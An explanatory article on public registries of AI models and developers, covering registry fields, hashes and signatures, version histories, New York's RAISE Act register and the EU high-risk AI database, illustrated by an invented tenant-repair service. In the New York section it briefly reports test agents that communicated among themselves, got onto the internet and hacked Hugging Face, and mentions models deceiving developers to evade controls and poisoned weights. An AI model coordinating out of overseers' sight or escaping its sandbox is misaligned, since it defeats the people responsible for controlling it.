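# Public registries of AI models and developers: version histories, provenance and auditability

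## What a model registry records

A registry of AI models lists models, the services that run on them, or the companies behind them, with the same fields for every entry. Governments, companies and open-source projects keep registries. New York State registers large AI developers, while the European Union and China register certain kinds of system. The website Hugging Face catalogues downloadable models, and Apple publishes a log of the software on its AI servers. Some registries are ordinary databases whose keepers can edit or delete any entry. Others are append-only logs or blockchain records, which let outsiders detect later alterations.

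Registries are common outside AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps lists of food facilities, drugs and medical devices. Its medical device database records each device's identifier, product name, model and version. When a company registers, it has to name an agent who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that anyone with a claim against the company knows where to deliver it.

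An AI service is harder to identify than a food factory because one name can cover several separate things. In an invented example, Brightmoor Ltd offers a hosted service called Sortwell, which runs on Brightmoor's servers and which customers reach over the internet. Brightmoor took an openly available language model, trained it further on letters from tenants, and made the result available at a web address. A city's housing office sends repair requests to that address, and Sortwell returns them ranked by urgency.

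### Developer, model, service and use

A registry could hold an entry for Brightmoor, for the model, for Sortwell as a service, or for the housing office's use of Sortwell. A reader who has one of these entries usually cannot work out the others from it.

The developer's entry is the most conventional. McKernon and colleagues say it would normally contain the legal name of the developer or owner, any trade names, a business registration or tax number, the legal form, a registered address, and contact details, including an emergency contact. Most of this information rarely changes, and much of it is already public in company registers.

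Strictly speaking, a model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. The *Model Documentation Form* that accompanies the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the usual fields: the model's name, its publicly available versions, the date of first release, the licence, the intended uses, and the parent model if the provider made this one by modifying another. For Sortwell's model, the parent is the open model that Brightmoor started from. McKernon and colleagues add a status field, which shows whether a version is on the market or its maker has recalled it.

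The service needs its own entry because much of its behaviour comes from outside the weights. The provider adds a system prompt (standing instructions to the model), filters that block or rewrite answers, and routing rules that decide which copy of the model handles a request. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that filters alone can make a service behave quite differently from the model inside it, and that a provider can redirect traffic to another version without changing any model file. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a forum of national cybersecurity agencies, accordingly lists fields for the model and the system separately in its voluntary guidance on inventories of AI components. The model fields include name, version, producer and lineage. The system fields include a separate name, version, producer and date of last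 update, as well as the system's components and the data flows between them. A registry of hosted services would normally add the web address.

Finally, the registry records which organisation uses the service, for what purpose, and since when. This organisation is called the deployer, here the housing office. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools in this way after a mayoral order in 2019, giving the agency, the tool's name, its purpose and the date it entered use. One service can have hundreds of deployers, and the same ranking error may injure somebody at one deployer but only annoy another.

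The designers of a registry have to decide what counts as a version. According to McKernon and colleagues, GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication, differing in size by a factor of more than a thousand, and at least fifty models have since come under that name. Registering each one separately would overwhelm developers and the registry's staff, but a single entry for all of them, though simpler, would be nearly useless to someone who needs to know which model gave a particular answer.

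### Public and private registries

The term "model registry" has two meanings, which causes confusion. In its 2024 review of AI regulation, the research organisation Convergence Analysis distinguishes governance registries, which track models in real-world use, from engineering registries, which are typically private databases that developers use to compare training runs. Some governance registries are open to the public, and others only to regulators.

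Private registries can be far more detailed than anything a government collects. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the one kept by the AI training team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute. The team trains a model in two stages, converts the weights to a standard format, puts them on a server and tests them. Each of these five steps produces a small file that records the actual paths, settings and upstream sources. A copy stays in the same folder as the weights, so the history is kept with them. The team also grades each link between steps. The best grade means that one step directly read the file from the step before, a lower one means only that the folder names match, and "missing" means that nobody can confirm the link. Under the team's rules, the name and network address of a running service identify only its endpoint, never the version of the model behind it.

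That rule is directly relevant to public registries, which often have little more information than a name and an address. A provider with records like these could state exactly which weights it served on any day, but outsiders would learn this only if the provider published the records or had to hand them over.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The American standards agency NIST specifies SHA-256, among other hash algorithms, in its *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015). SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a single word or a file of many gigabytes. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalising the first letter changes only one bit of the text, but the hash then begins 185f8db3. Nobody has a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to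 construct a file that fits a hash chosen in advance.

This works for weights as well as text. If Brightmoor released its weights and the registry entry held their hash, anyone could download the file, compute its hash themselves and compare the two. The hashes would differ if even one of the billions of numbers in the file had been changed.

The comparison requires the file, which users of a hosted model never hold. Where there is no file to distribute, the *Model Documentation Form* accepts the service's web address as evidence of authenticity. An address is a much weaker identifier, since Brightmoor can put new weights behind the same one in an afternoon. Regulators can request the authenticity evidence, but it is not intended for the companies that build products on the model, even though they are the ones who would notice a swap.

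A matching hash also does not show how the weights were produced. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild the program from its source code and check that the hashes agree. This doesn't work for training, because two runs of the same procedure give different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the order in which chips schedule their work varies slightly from run to run, as does the resulting rounding, and that the differences compound over millions of steps. So if an attacker took over Brightmoor's training computers and planted a hidden behaviour, Brightmoor would register the hash of the poisoned file, every later check would succeed, and rerunning the training could not expose the problem.

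A digital signature links a statement to the holder of a key. Brightmoor keeps one key secret and publishes its counterpart. It writes "Sortwell model 1.0 has the hash 7be1…", signs the sentence with the secret key, and puts both the sentence and the signature in the registry. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the signature came from Brightmoor's secret key and that the sentence has not changed since. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it.

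A signed statement can still be false, and the signer may not be the model's producer. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group has separate fields for the producer of a model and the author of the inventory, and the author is the one who signs. A signature also does not stop Brightmoor from signing a different statement next month and taking the first one down.

### Overwritten and retained records

Suppose Brightmoor's entry lists "version 1.0" and the company changes it to "version 2.0" in March. With an overwritten record, a reader in April cannot tell which version was listed in February. A retained record keeps both values and the dates when each was current.

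Some records show that something changed but not what. In the G7 guidance, for example, the date field for a system holds only the date of its most recent update. The inventory's own version number shows that earlier versions existed, but readers can compare them only if they saved copies.

Retention also has a weakness, because the party that holds the old states may have the most reason to lose them. Providers that sign the European code of practice must keep earlier versions of their model documentation for ten years, according to the law firm Kennedys. They store these versions themselves and show the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. This helps a regulator with a specific suspicion but not a tenant. Cesarano and Monperrus set a stricter condition, that a customer who wants to hold a provider to one version needs either a local copy of it or a neutral registry that cannot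 alter its past records. Customers of a hosted model generally have neither.

### What accountability requires

After an AI agent (a system that acts online with some autonomy) causes harm, investigators have to find out which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts it. For a registry this comes down to three questions:

1. Who is responsible?
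2. What was running on a given date?
3. Can someone other than the keeper check the answers?

Responsibility rarely falls on one party. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that would connect an action to the agent, its user, its developers and its deployer. If Sortwell misjudges a letter, responsibility may be shared among the maker of the open parent model, Brightmoor, and the housing office that relied on the ranking. A registry of developers might name only one of them.

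Answering the question about dates requires a retained record that covers the service as well as the weights. Even a perfect record would show only what state Sortwell was in on 4 October. Connecting that state to one tenant's letter requires a log of individual requests. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) sketches an identifier in two parts, one shared by every running copy of a system and one unique to a particular copy. Cesarano and Monperrus go further and propose that the provider tag each answer with the identifiers of the weights, prompt, filters and settings that produced it. They report that no mainstream serving software does this today.

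Outsiders may want to check whether a registry entry has changed since its author wrote it, and whether it matches the model that is actually running. A registry can support the first check without supporting the second. Signatures and append-only logs are used for the first. For the second, a hash is enough if the weights are downloadable, but a hosted model requires evidence from the server itself, such as an attestation, which is a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running.

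### One service, four changes

Sortwell goes through four changes in a year. The web address and the name on the website stay the same throughout.

In March, Brightmoor trains the model on newer letters and replaces the weights. In June, it cuts its costs with a quantized copy, a compressed version that stores each number in the weights with less precision. Operators commonly keep the original's name for such a copy, although it is a different file. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that compression can measurably reduce accuracy on cases near a decision boundary, which for Sortwell are letters on the line between urgent and routine. In September, a staff member adds an instruction to the system prompt to treat reports of damp as routine unless the tenant mentions a child. In November, a larger firm, Castellan Group, buys the service and the model from Brightmoor.

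| Change | Developer entry | Model entry | Service entry | Use entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March: new weights | No change | Version, release date, hash | Version, date of last update | No change, unless it names the model version |
| June: compressed copy | No change | Hash, parent model; often not the name | Date of last update, if Brightmoor counts this as an update | No change |
| September: new system prompt | No change | No change | Version and date of last update, at most | No change, unless the purpose itself shifts |
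| November: new owner | New entry for Castellan, with its legal name and contact | Owner; hash and original producer stay the same | Provider, contact | Supplier's name |

The September change to the prompt is the most likely to go unnoticed. A careful provider following the G7 guidance might mention the prompt among the system's components, but the guidance has no named field for it. A model registry would correctly show no change, because the weights are identical.

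The sale in November creates a separate problem because Castellan now owns the model but did not make it. A registry with a single "developer or owner" field can list only one of the two companies, and if it overwrites the field, the entry no longer names the company that ran Sortwell until November.

Suppose that on 4 October Sortwell ranks a letter about a damp, sagging ceiling as routine. The ceiling comes down, and in December the tenant's lawyer looks Sortwell up. If the entry has been overwritten, she finds Castellan's name, version 2.0 and a date in November. She can't tell whether the cause was the March weights, the June compression or the September prompt. A retained entry for the service, with a dated line for each change, would at least show her that the prompt had changed a few weeks before the letter. Brightmoor could have kept the prompt's wording private by registering a hash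 of the text in September. A court could later use the hash to confirm that the prompt it received was the one Brightmoor had registered.

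## New York's register of frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York State will have to publish a list of the companies that build the largest AI models. Earlier American proposals were more ambitious and called for registries of the models themselves.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

A few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what companies chose to tell them about such systems. Their proposed registry would cover models at or slightly above GPT-4's level. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model or data files. They would disclose this information confidentially to a secure government office, for instance in the Department of Commerce,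 which already handles export controls. The draft European law at the time would have put details of these models in a public database, but Hadfield and her co-authors thought some commercial details needed more protection.

They also wanted a ban on deploying or using an unregistered model. Customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, and the government would not have to find every offender itself.

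McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed design the following year. Developers would register a model before giving the public access to it if the model passed any one of several thresholds: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, 10¹⁴ tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data, or 10¹² parameters active while it runs. The threshold for training operations was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on data from dangerous fields such as biological weapons.

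Besides the company details, an entry would give the number of parameters and the computing power used, each accurate to within 10%. It would also cover the amount and types of training data, the general architecture, the licence, the security measures, the results of any safety tests the developer had run, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

The rules for updates are modelled on drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer register medicines together if they have the same active ingredient and differ only in dose. Similarly, a developer could group its models into a family and file a full entry only for the most capable members. A later version would need a full entry if it exceeded the previous best by about 20% in size, computing power, training data or a dangerous capability. If the largest registered member had 400 billion parameters,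 a successor with 450 billion and otherwise similar training would only need to be listed by name, while one with 500 billion would need a full entry. Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

This would at least leave a list of version names, but the 20% rule is a poor guide to changes in behaviour. McKernon and colleagues themselves point out that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) takes far less computing power than the original training but can have a disproportionate effect on a model's behaviour. A developer could give the changed model a new name without explaining the change, unless it raised the model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

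The public could look up whether a given developer had registered a given model, but the rest of the registry would be confidential. The precedents work in a similar way. Under the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, companies register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. The public can read how a chemical is classified and labelled, but not its full composition or how the company makes it. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, records which of them a laboratory holds and who has access, and supports these records with inspections and background checks. Hadfield and colleagues cited the registration of securities dealers and of companies that handle nuclear material as precedents.

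### Objections to a national registry

McKernon and colleagues tried to limit the burden on developers. Their registry would collect information that developers already have and would not require new tests. They rejected the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 because they thought these would put developers under constant administrative pressure without revealing much more about safety. Their approach is reasonable for a handful of very large companies. McKernon and colleagues conceded that the thresholds might one day cover start-ups, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork.

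Trade secrets are harder to deal with. Training data gives developers much of their advantage over competitors, and disclosing its sources can expose them to lawsuits. McKernon and colleagues therefore left the data's sources and copyright status out of the initial registry. This makes registration easier to accept, but the record then lacks much of the model's provenance. An entry would show how many tokens of text and labelled images a developer had trained on, but not where it got them.

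A central store of such information would also attract thieves and spies. McKernon and colleagues themselves cite a 2015 breach in which attackers based in China took 22.1 million records from the US Office of Personnel Management. They propose securing the registry and keeping the most dangerous details out of it, including the locations of data centres. However, they would still have developers submit summaries of successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and elsewhere they list test results among the information that could help an attacker, so the registry would still hold material useful to anyone who broke in.

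Finally, compulsory registration could become licensing by stealth. McKernon and colleagues insist that the two differ, because a licence decides in advance who may do something and the authority can withdraw it, whereas their registry would set no standard for a model to meet. Enforcement makes this distinction less clear. Hadfield and colleagues wanted de-registration as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosures. Combined with a ban on using unregistered models, that would take a model off the market, much as losing a licence would. McKernon and colleagues also deny that the registry is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, yet they list licences, tiered access and compulsory off switches among the things it could later support. They are open about this, so it is hardly stealth, but a company that objects to licensing has good reason to object to the registry as well.

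### Section 1428

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act avoids most of these disputes by collecting much less information. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed the next spring addressed her concerns by aligning the act with California's law.

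The register is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, the text of which is in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). No "large frontier developer" may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement has to identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in the state;
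- its owners, meaning anyone with 5% or more of a private company, now or in the previous five years, or anyone with 50% or more of a publicly traded one;
- a first, second and third contact for the company.

A developer has to file if it meets two tests in the act's definitions, which the New York State Senate publishes in the amending bill. First, it must have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the developer's later fine-tuning. Second, to be "large", the developer and its affiliates must have had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brightmoor, the small company behind the invented Sortwell service, would fail both tests.

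The register uses the computing-power threshold that McKernon and colleagues suggested, 10²⁶ operations, which they warned would need regular revision. In 2024, the computing power needed for a given level of ability was halving every eight or nine months. If that pace held, a developer in January 2027 could use about a tenth of the computing power to match what 10²⁶ operations would have achieved in September 2024, and would not have to register.

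A statement lasts at most two years. The developer has to renew it earlier if any of the information changes materially or if ownership of a frontier model passes to someone else. The second trigger is odd because the form has no field for models, so a large developer that sold a model would have to file a new statement but would not have to name the model in it.

The register lists companies, not models or versions. If Castellan Group, the firm that bought Sortwell, were a large frontier developer, it could replace the weights, compress them and rewrite the system prompt without changing its statement. The office that keeps the register could add fields for models, though the statute does not require it to. The statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and a separate section lets the office make rules and consider further reporting requirements.

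The public will see even less than the office, which must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. It is unclear whether the list will include addresses and owners, since the law neither requires nor forbids this. The contacts are meant to answer questions from the office and other government bodies. Nothing in the section authorizes them to accept legal papers for the developer, as the agent named in an ordinary corporate registration does. Someone with a claim against a developer could learn from the list that it had filed, but would probably already know its name. The act also gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

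The section does not require the office to keep superseded statements, date changes to the public list, or show which companies have dropped off it. Anyone who wants a record of who was on the list at a given time will have to save a copy then. The only history the form requires is the five-year list of former owners, which applies only to private companies.

A developer that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue threshold for filing. McKernon and colleagues preferred a percentage of turnover because a fixed fine that hurts a small company means little to a large one. New York's penalty seems too small to worry any company on the register, though few would want the publicity of operating in the state illegally.

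The penalty set specifically for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, but news reports have linked the register with much larger fines. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), for example, mentions fines of $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, alongside the obligation to register. Those fines come from a different section, under which the attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to publish or submit required documents, failing to report an incident, making certain false statements, or breaking its own safety framework. The attorney general might argue that this section also covers a missing disclosure statement, because the statement is a required document.

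### Transparency reports

Every frontier developer, including those too small for the register, must publish information about its models on its own website. This transparency report is due before or when the developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It gives the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card or model card, which many already publish at launch.

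California introduced the same reports a year earlier through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, describes the two states' required reports as identical, along with the safety frameworks that large developers must publish. A developer can therefore write one report for both states, which is the kind of compatibility that McKernon and colleagues wanted between registries.

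The reports are more useful than the register for establishing what was running on a given date, because they include release dates and a developer must produce a new report for each major model. But the reports are not required to include the model's name, version number, hash or parent model.

The developer also has a large say in what counts as a new version. Each large developer's safety framework must describe how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Two companies could make the same change and, each following its own framework, reach different conclusions. Better filters, a compressed copy or a new system prompt might never require a new report. The framework is public, so outsiders can at least see the company's criteria. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

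*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, explains that these laws trust companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to verify what they are told. For the history of a particular model, New York's law relies much more on trust than on verification. It does not require developers to send transparency reports to the state or keep old ones online, so a company could replace an earlier report with a shorter one. The ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and the company's own framework, and would not obviously cover a wrong answer about which version of a model a customer was using in a given month.

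Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The law firm Davis Polk notes that they must describe the nature of the redactions and the reasons for them, and keep the full text for five years. This is the act's clearest record-keeping duty, but it applies to text removed from reports and doesn't require developers to keep earlier versions of the model.

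### Confidential incident reports

Frontier developers give more sensitive information directly to the state. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of establishing that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

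The definition is narrow. It covers injury or death resulting from tampering with model weights, theft of weights, or loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls is included only if it does so outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The definition would not cover the collapse of one tenant's ceiling after Sortwell misjudged a letter.

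A report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Again, neither the model's name nor its version is required. Members of the public can also submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, as are the summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use that large developers send to the office every three months or on another agreed schedule. From 2028, the office will produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents it has reviewed. The report should show roughly how often incidents occur, but readers will not be able to match an incident to a company on the register or to a transparency report.

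New York's law leaves a particularly large gap around internal models, because it requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a group of AI agents with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, which the public could not have looked up. McKernon and colleagues had accepted the same gap in their design. They acknowledged that a model could cause harm during testing, but thought that registering models during development would demand too much of governments for the time being.

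Narayan suggests that states could exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials in states without a similar law, but it would not give outsiders anything to check.

### The first registrations

The register belongs to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers pay the office's running costs, and the department sets each developer's share. In September 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that DIGIT had just found its first full-time employee.

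Seven weeks later, on 10 November, the office opened its registration portal, according to the department's announcement as reported in EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week after that, the attorney general, Letitia James, announced her own enforcement unit, for which she was still hiring. Developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. EconoTimes does not name any company as having registered by 18 November. Chip Dispatch names OpenAI and Anthropic, but only as companies that will have to register. The state does not have to publish the list until 1 January, when the rest of the act takes effect.

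The Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI in June 2026 and has since drawn up a federal framework for reviewing individual models, but there is no public register. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI…*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. By 13 October, the White House had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models it covered, who had access to the text, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Anyone can read New York's rules, though the register they create contains little. Under the federal system, an outsider could not find out whether a particular model needed review or whether it had passed.

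## The European Union's database of high-risk AI systems

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires a public database of AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and public benefits. Its entries will describe individual systems and the public bodies that use them, while New York's register lists only companies. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which shortened some entries and postponed many related rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has put a trial version of the database online, but the final version will probably not open before the second half of 2027.

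### Who has to register

*Article 49*, *Article 71* and *Annex VIII* of the Act set out the rules, and the European Commission publishes them online as amended. A provider must register itself and its system before first putting the system on the EU market or into service. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under their own name. Brightmoor is the provider of Sortwell, the invented service that ranks tenants' repair requests.

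The duty covers systems for the uses listed in the eight areas of Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. The database excludes AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water supply and road traffic, are registered in national databases instead, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the trial site.

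A system can fall within one of the eight areas without being high-risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider may itself conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider must still register the system, but with a much shorter entry.

Before a public body such as a city starts using a high-risk system, it must also register itself, select the system in the database and record its use. Private employers and banks have no such duty. The Act also forbids public authorities to use a high-risk system that they find missing from the database. This gives providers who want to sell to governments a reason to register, much as Hadfield and colleagues intended with their ban on unregistered models.

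Suppose the housing office that uses Sortwell is in an EU city. Annex III covers systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential public services, and ranking repairs is a borderline case. Brightmoor could argue that Sortwell falls outside Annex III and not register it at all. It could accept that Sortwell is covered but claim an exemption on the grounds that the ranking only prepares work for the office's staff. Or it could treat Sortwell as high-risk and file a full entry. Brightmoor makes the initial decision, though an authority might later disagree.

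### The fields

The provider proves its identity and then fills in one form for each system. The table compares the main fields for high-risk systems, systems whose providers have claimed an exemption, and high-risk systems in the database's non-public section, which covers policing, migration and borders.

| Field | High-risk, public | Exempted by its provider, public | High-risk, non-public |
|---|---|---|---|
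| Provider's name and contact details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade name and traceability reference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data used and operating logic | Yes | No | No |
| Condition for the exemption | Not applicable | Yes | Not applicable |
| Status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate from an outside assessor, if any | Yes | No | No |
| Member states where it is available | Yes | No, since 2026 | Yes |
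| Declaration of conformity | Yes | No | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | No | No |
| Version number or list of changes | No | No | No |

The full public entry includes the declaration of conformity, which is the provider's signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for use, which should tell a reader what the system is for and how to use it properly. Article 71 makes the provider responsible for entering this information but does not require the Commission to check that it is accurate.

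A public body's entry is shorter. It has contact details for the body and for the person who submitted the entry, a link to the provider's entry, and a summary of the body's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. If the body also had to assess the effects on personal data, the entry includes a summary of that assessment too. A tenant who knew only that the housing office used some kind of software could follow the link to Sortwell and then to Brightmoor. Annex VIII has no field for the date the body began using the system.

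If Brightmoor claimed the exemption, the tenant would lose this link too. The duty on public bodies covers only high-risk systems, so the housing office would not have to register its use or publish a summary of its assessment. Some Dutch and British public bodies list their algorithms in separate national registers, which do not depend on whether the provider considers a system high-risk.

### Updates without a history

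Annex VIII requires providers and public bodies to submit their information and keep it "up to date". An entry should therefore be correct when somebody reads it, but the annex does not require it to show its earlier contents.

Two of the fields could help a little. Besides the trade name, the provider gives any "additional unambiguous reference" that allows people to identify and trace the system. A careful provider could give a version number or a hash, but a product code that never changes would seem to satisfy the wording too. The status field shows whether a system is on the market or in service, is no longer on the market or in service, or has been recalled. The tenant's lawyer could learn from it that Brightmoor had recalled Sortwell, but not when or why.

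Neither Article 71 nor the annex requires the Commission to keep earlier versions of entries. The Commission decides what the software does, after consulting experts, so it could add a history without changing the law. The trial version shows no sign of one. Its list of systems, the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, gives each system's identification number, name, provider, input data, area and status, but no version or date of last change. The matching list of uses by public bodies, the European Commission's *Deployments*, gives a single date for each entry. The trial site's questions and answers explain how to register but not how to amend an entry or what happens to the old text.

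One argument against keeping everything is that entries contain the names and contact details of individual employees, and the Act allows personal data in the database only as far as necessary. The Commission could remove these details from old entries and keep the rest.

Outsiders could also build a history, because the public part of the database must be machine-readable. A university or newspaper could download it every night and publish the differences. This would be cheap and probably effective, provided somebody started early and kept going. A provider could still dispute an outsider's copy, since the annex does not require a hash or signature for the entry as a whole.

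The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record a version history, but not to publish it. Their technical documentation must include the system's version, how it relates to earlier versions, and the relevant changes over its lifetime. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years and show it to national authorities on request. Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" may provide it in a simplified form. Publishing the version number and the date of each change would therefore take providers very little extra work, and the authorities could already check both.

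### Substantial modification

Some changes to a system create new duties, and the Act calls these "substantial modifications". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes the definition. The change must come after the system is on the market or in service, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

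According to the European Commission's general guidance on the Act, a substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment. The provider would then issue a new declaration of conformity and put a copy in the database. The declaration carries its date of issue, so an attentive reader might notice a change. But Article 49 does not mention modifications, and it is unclear whether the provider would have to create a new entry or could replace the document in the old one.

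Whether a change to Sortwell counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on what Brightmoor planned for. If its original assessment had foreseen regular retraining on newer letters, the new weights in March would not count. The compressed copy in June would count only if Brightmoor had not planned for it and the loss of accuracy affected compliance. The September instruction to treat damp as routine leaves the stated purpose unchanged, so it would count only if it made the rankings bad enough to breach the Act's requirements. Brightmoor would have to test for that, and a company may not think to do so after a quick change to a prompt. Providers of most Annex III systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so an outside assessor would be unlikely to catch the mistake.

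The November sale is different because Castellan would become the provider under Article 25 if it put its own name on Sortwell. It would then take on the provider's duties, including registration, and under the amended article Brightmoor would no longer be the system's provider. Brightmoor would still have to give Castellan enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell it about known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. These duties are sensible for future safety, but the annex does not require the public entry to keep Brightmoor's name.

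The definition fits exempted systems badly because their providers never carry out a conformity assessment. If a change made such a system high-risk, the exemption would end and the system would need a full entry, but the provider would again be the first to decide whether the change had made it high-risk.

### The dispute over exempted systems

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The Commission wanted to reduce the burden on companies whose systems operate in a high-risk area but perform tasks that are not themselves high-risk. For example, there is little reason to make a company register a tool that only sorts job applications by date, as it would have to for software that rejects applicants. Providers would still have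 had to document their reasons for claiming the exemption.

Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators feared a loophole in enforcement, according to *A view from Brussels*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The critics had a good point, because an authority can ask for a provider's written reasons only if it knows the system exists. Without registration, a provider that had wrongly exempted itself would have been very hard to find.

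Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council restored the registration duty in their provisional deal of May 2026, which Digital Watch summarised in *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*. In the final regulation, the Parliament and the Council call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they deleted two of the nine fields to make the requirements simpler and more proportionate.

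One removed item was a short summary of the grounds for the exemption, as the old text reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX shows. The other listed the member states where the system was available. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on, so Brightmoor's entry might now state only that Sortwell performs a preparatory task. Under the old rules, Brightmoor would also have had to explain why, perhaps by writing that staff read every letter before deciding on a repair. A tenant or former employee who knew that staff simply followed the ranking could have challenged that explanation much more easily than the name of a legal condition.

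The deletion saves providers very little work, since they must have their full reasoning ready for national authorities anyway. Losing the list of member states matters less for hosted services, which are often available everywhere, but a national authority can no longer use the list to find the exempted systems in its own country. The legislators also seem to have missed a cross-reference, because Article 49 still includes the deleted list among the fields for the non-public section.

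### Policing, migration and borders

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, including biometric systems used in those areas, go into a secure section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Article 49 does not provide for a public count of these systems, so outsiders may not learn how many there are.

These entries are also less detailed. They omit the data a system uses, its operating logic, any certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A police force that registers its use of a system does not have to include summaries of its impact assessments. If the provider has claimed an exemption, the entry omits the condition for it.

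There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this from the public, because someone who knew which data a border-screening tool relied on might find it easier to avoid detection. But that does not explain why the authorities' own section contains less about a police system than the public section does about hiring software. Supervisors can obtain documents in other ways, such as requesting the provider's assessment, but they would first have to suspect a problem.

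### Application dates and the trial site

The amendment postponed the main rules on high-risk systems because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. According to European Parliament Research's regularly updated briefing *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

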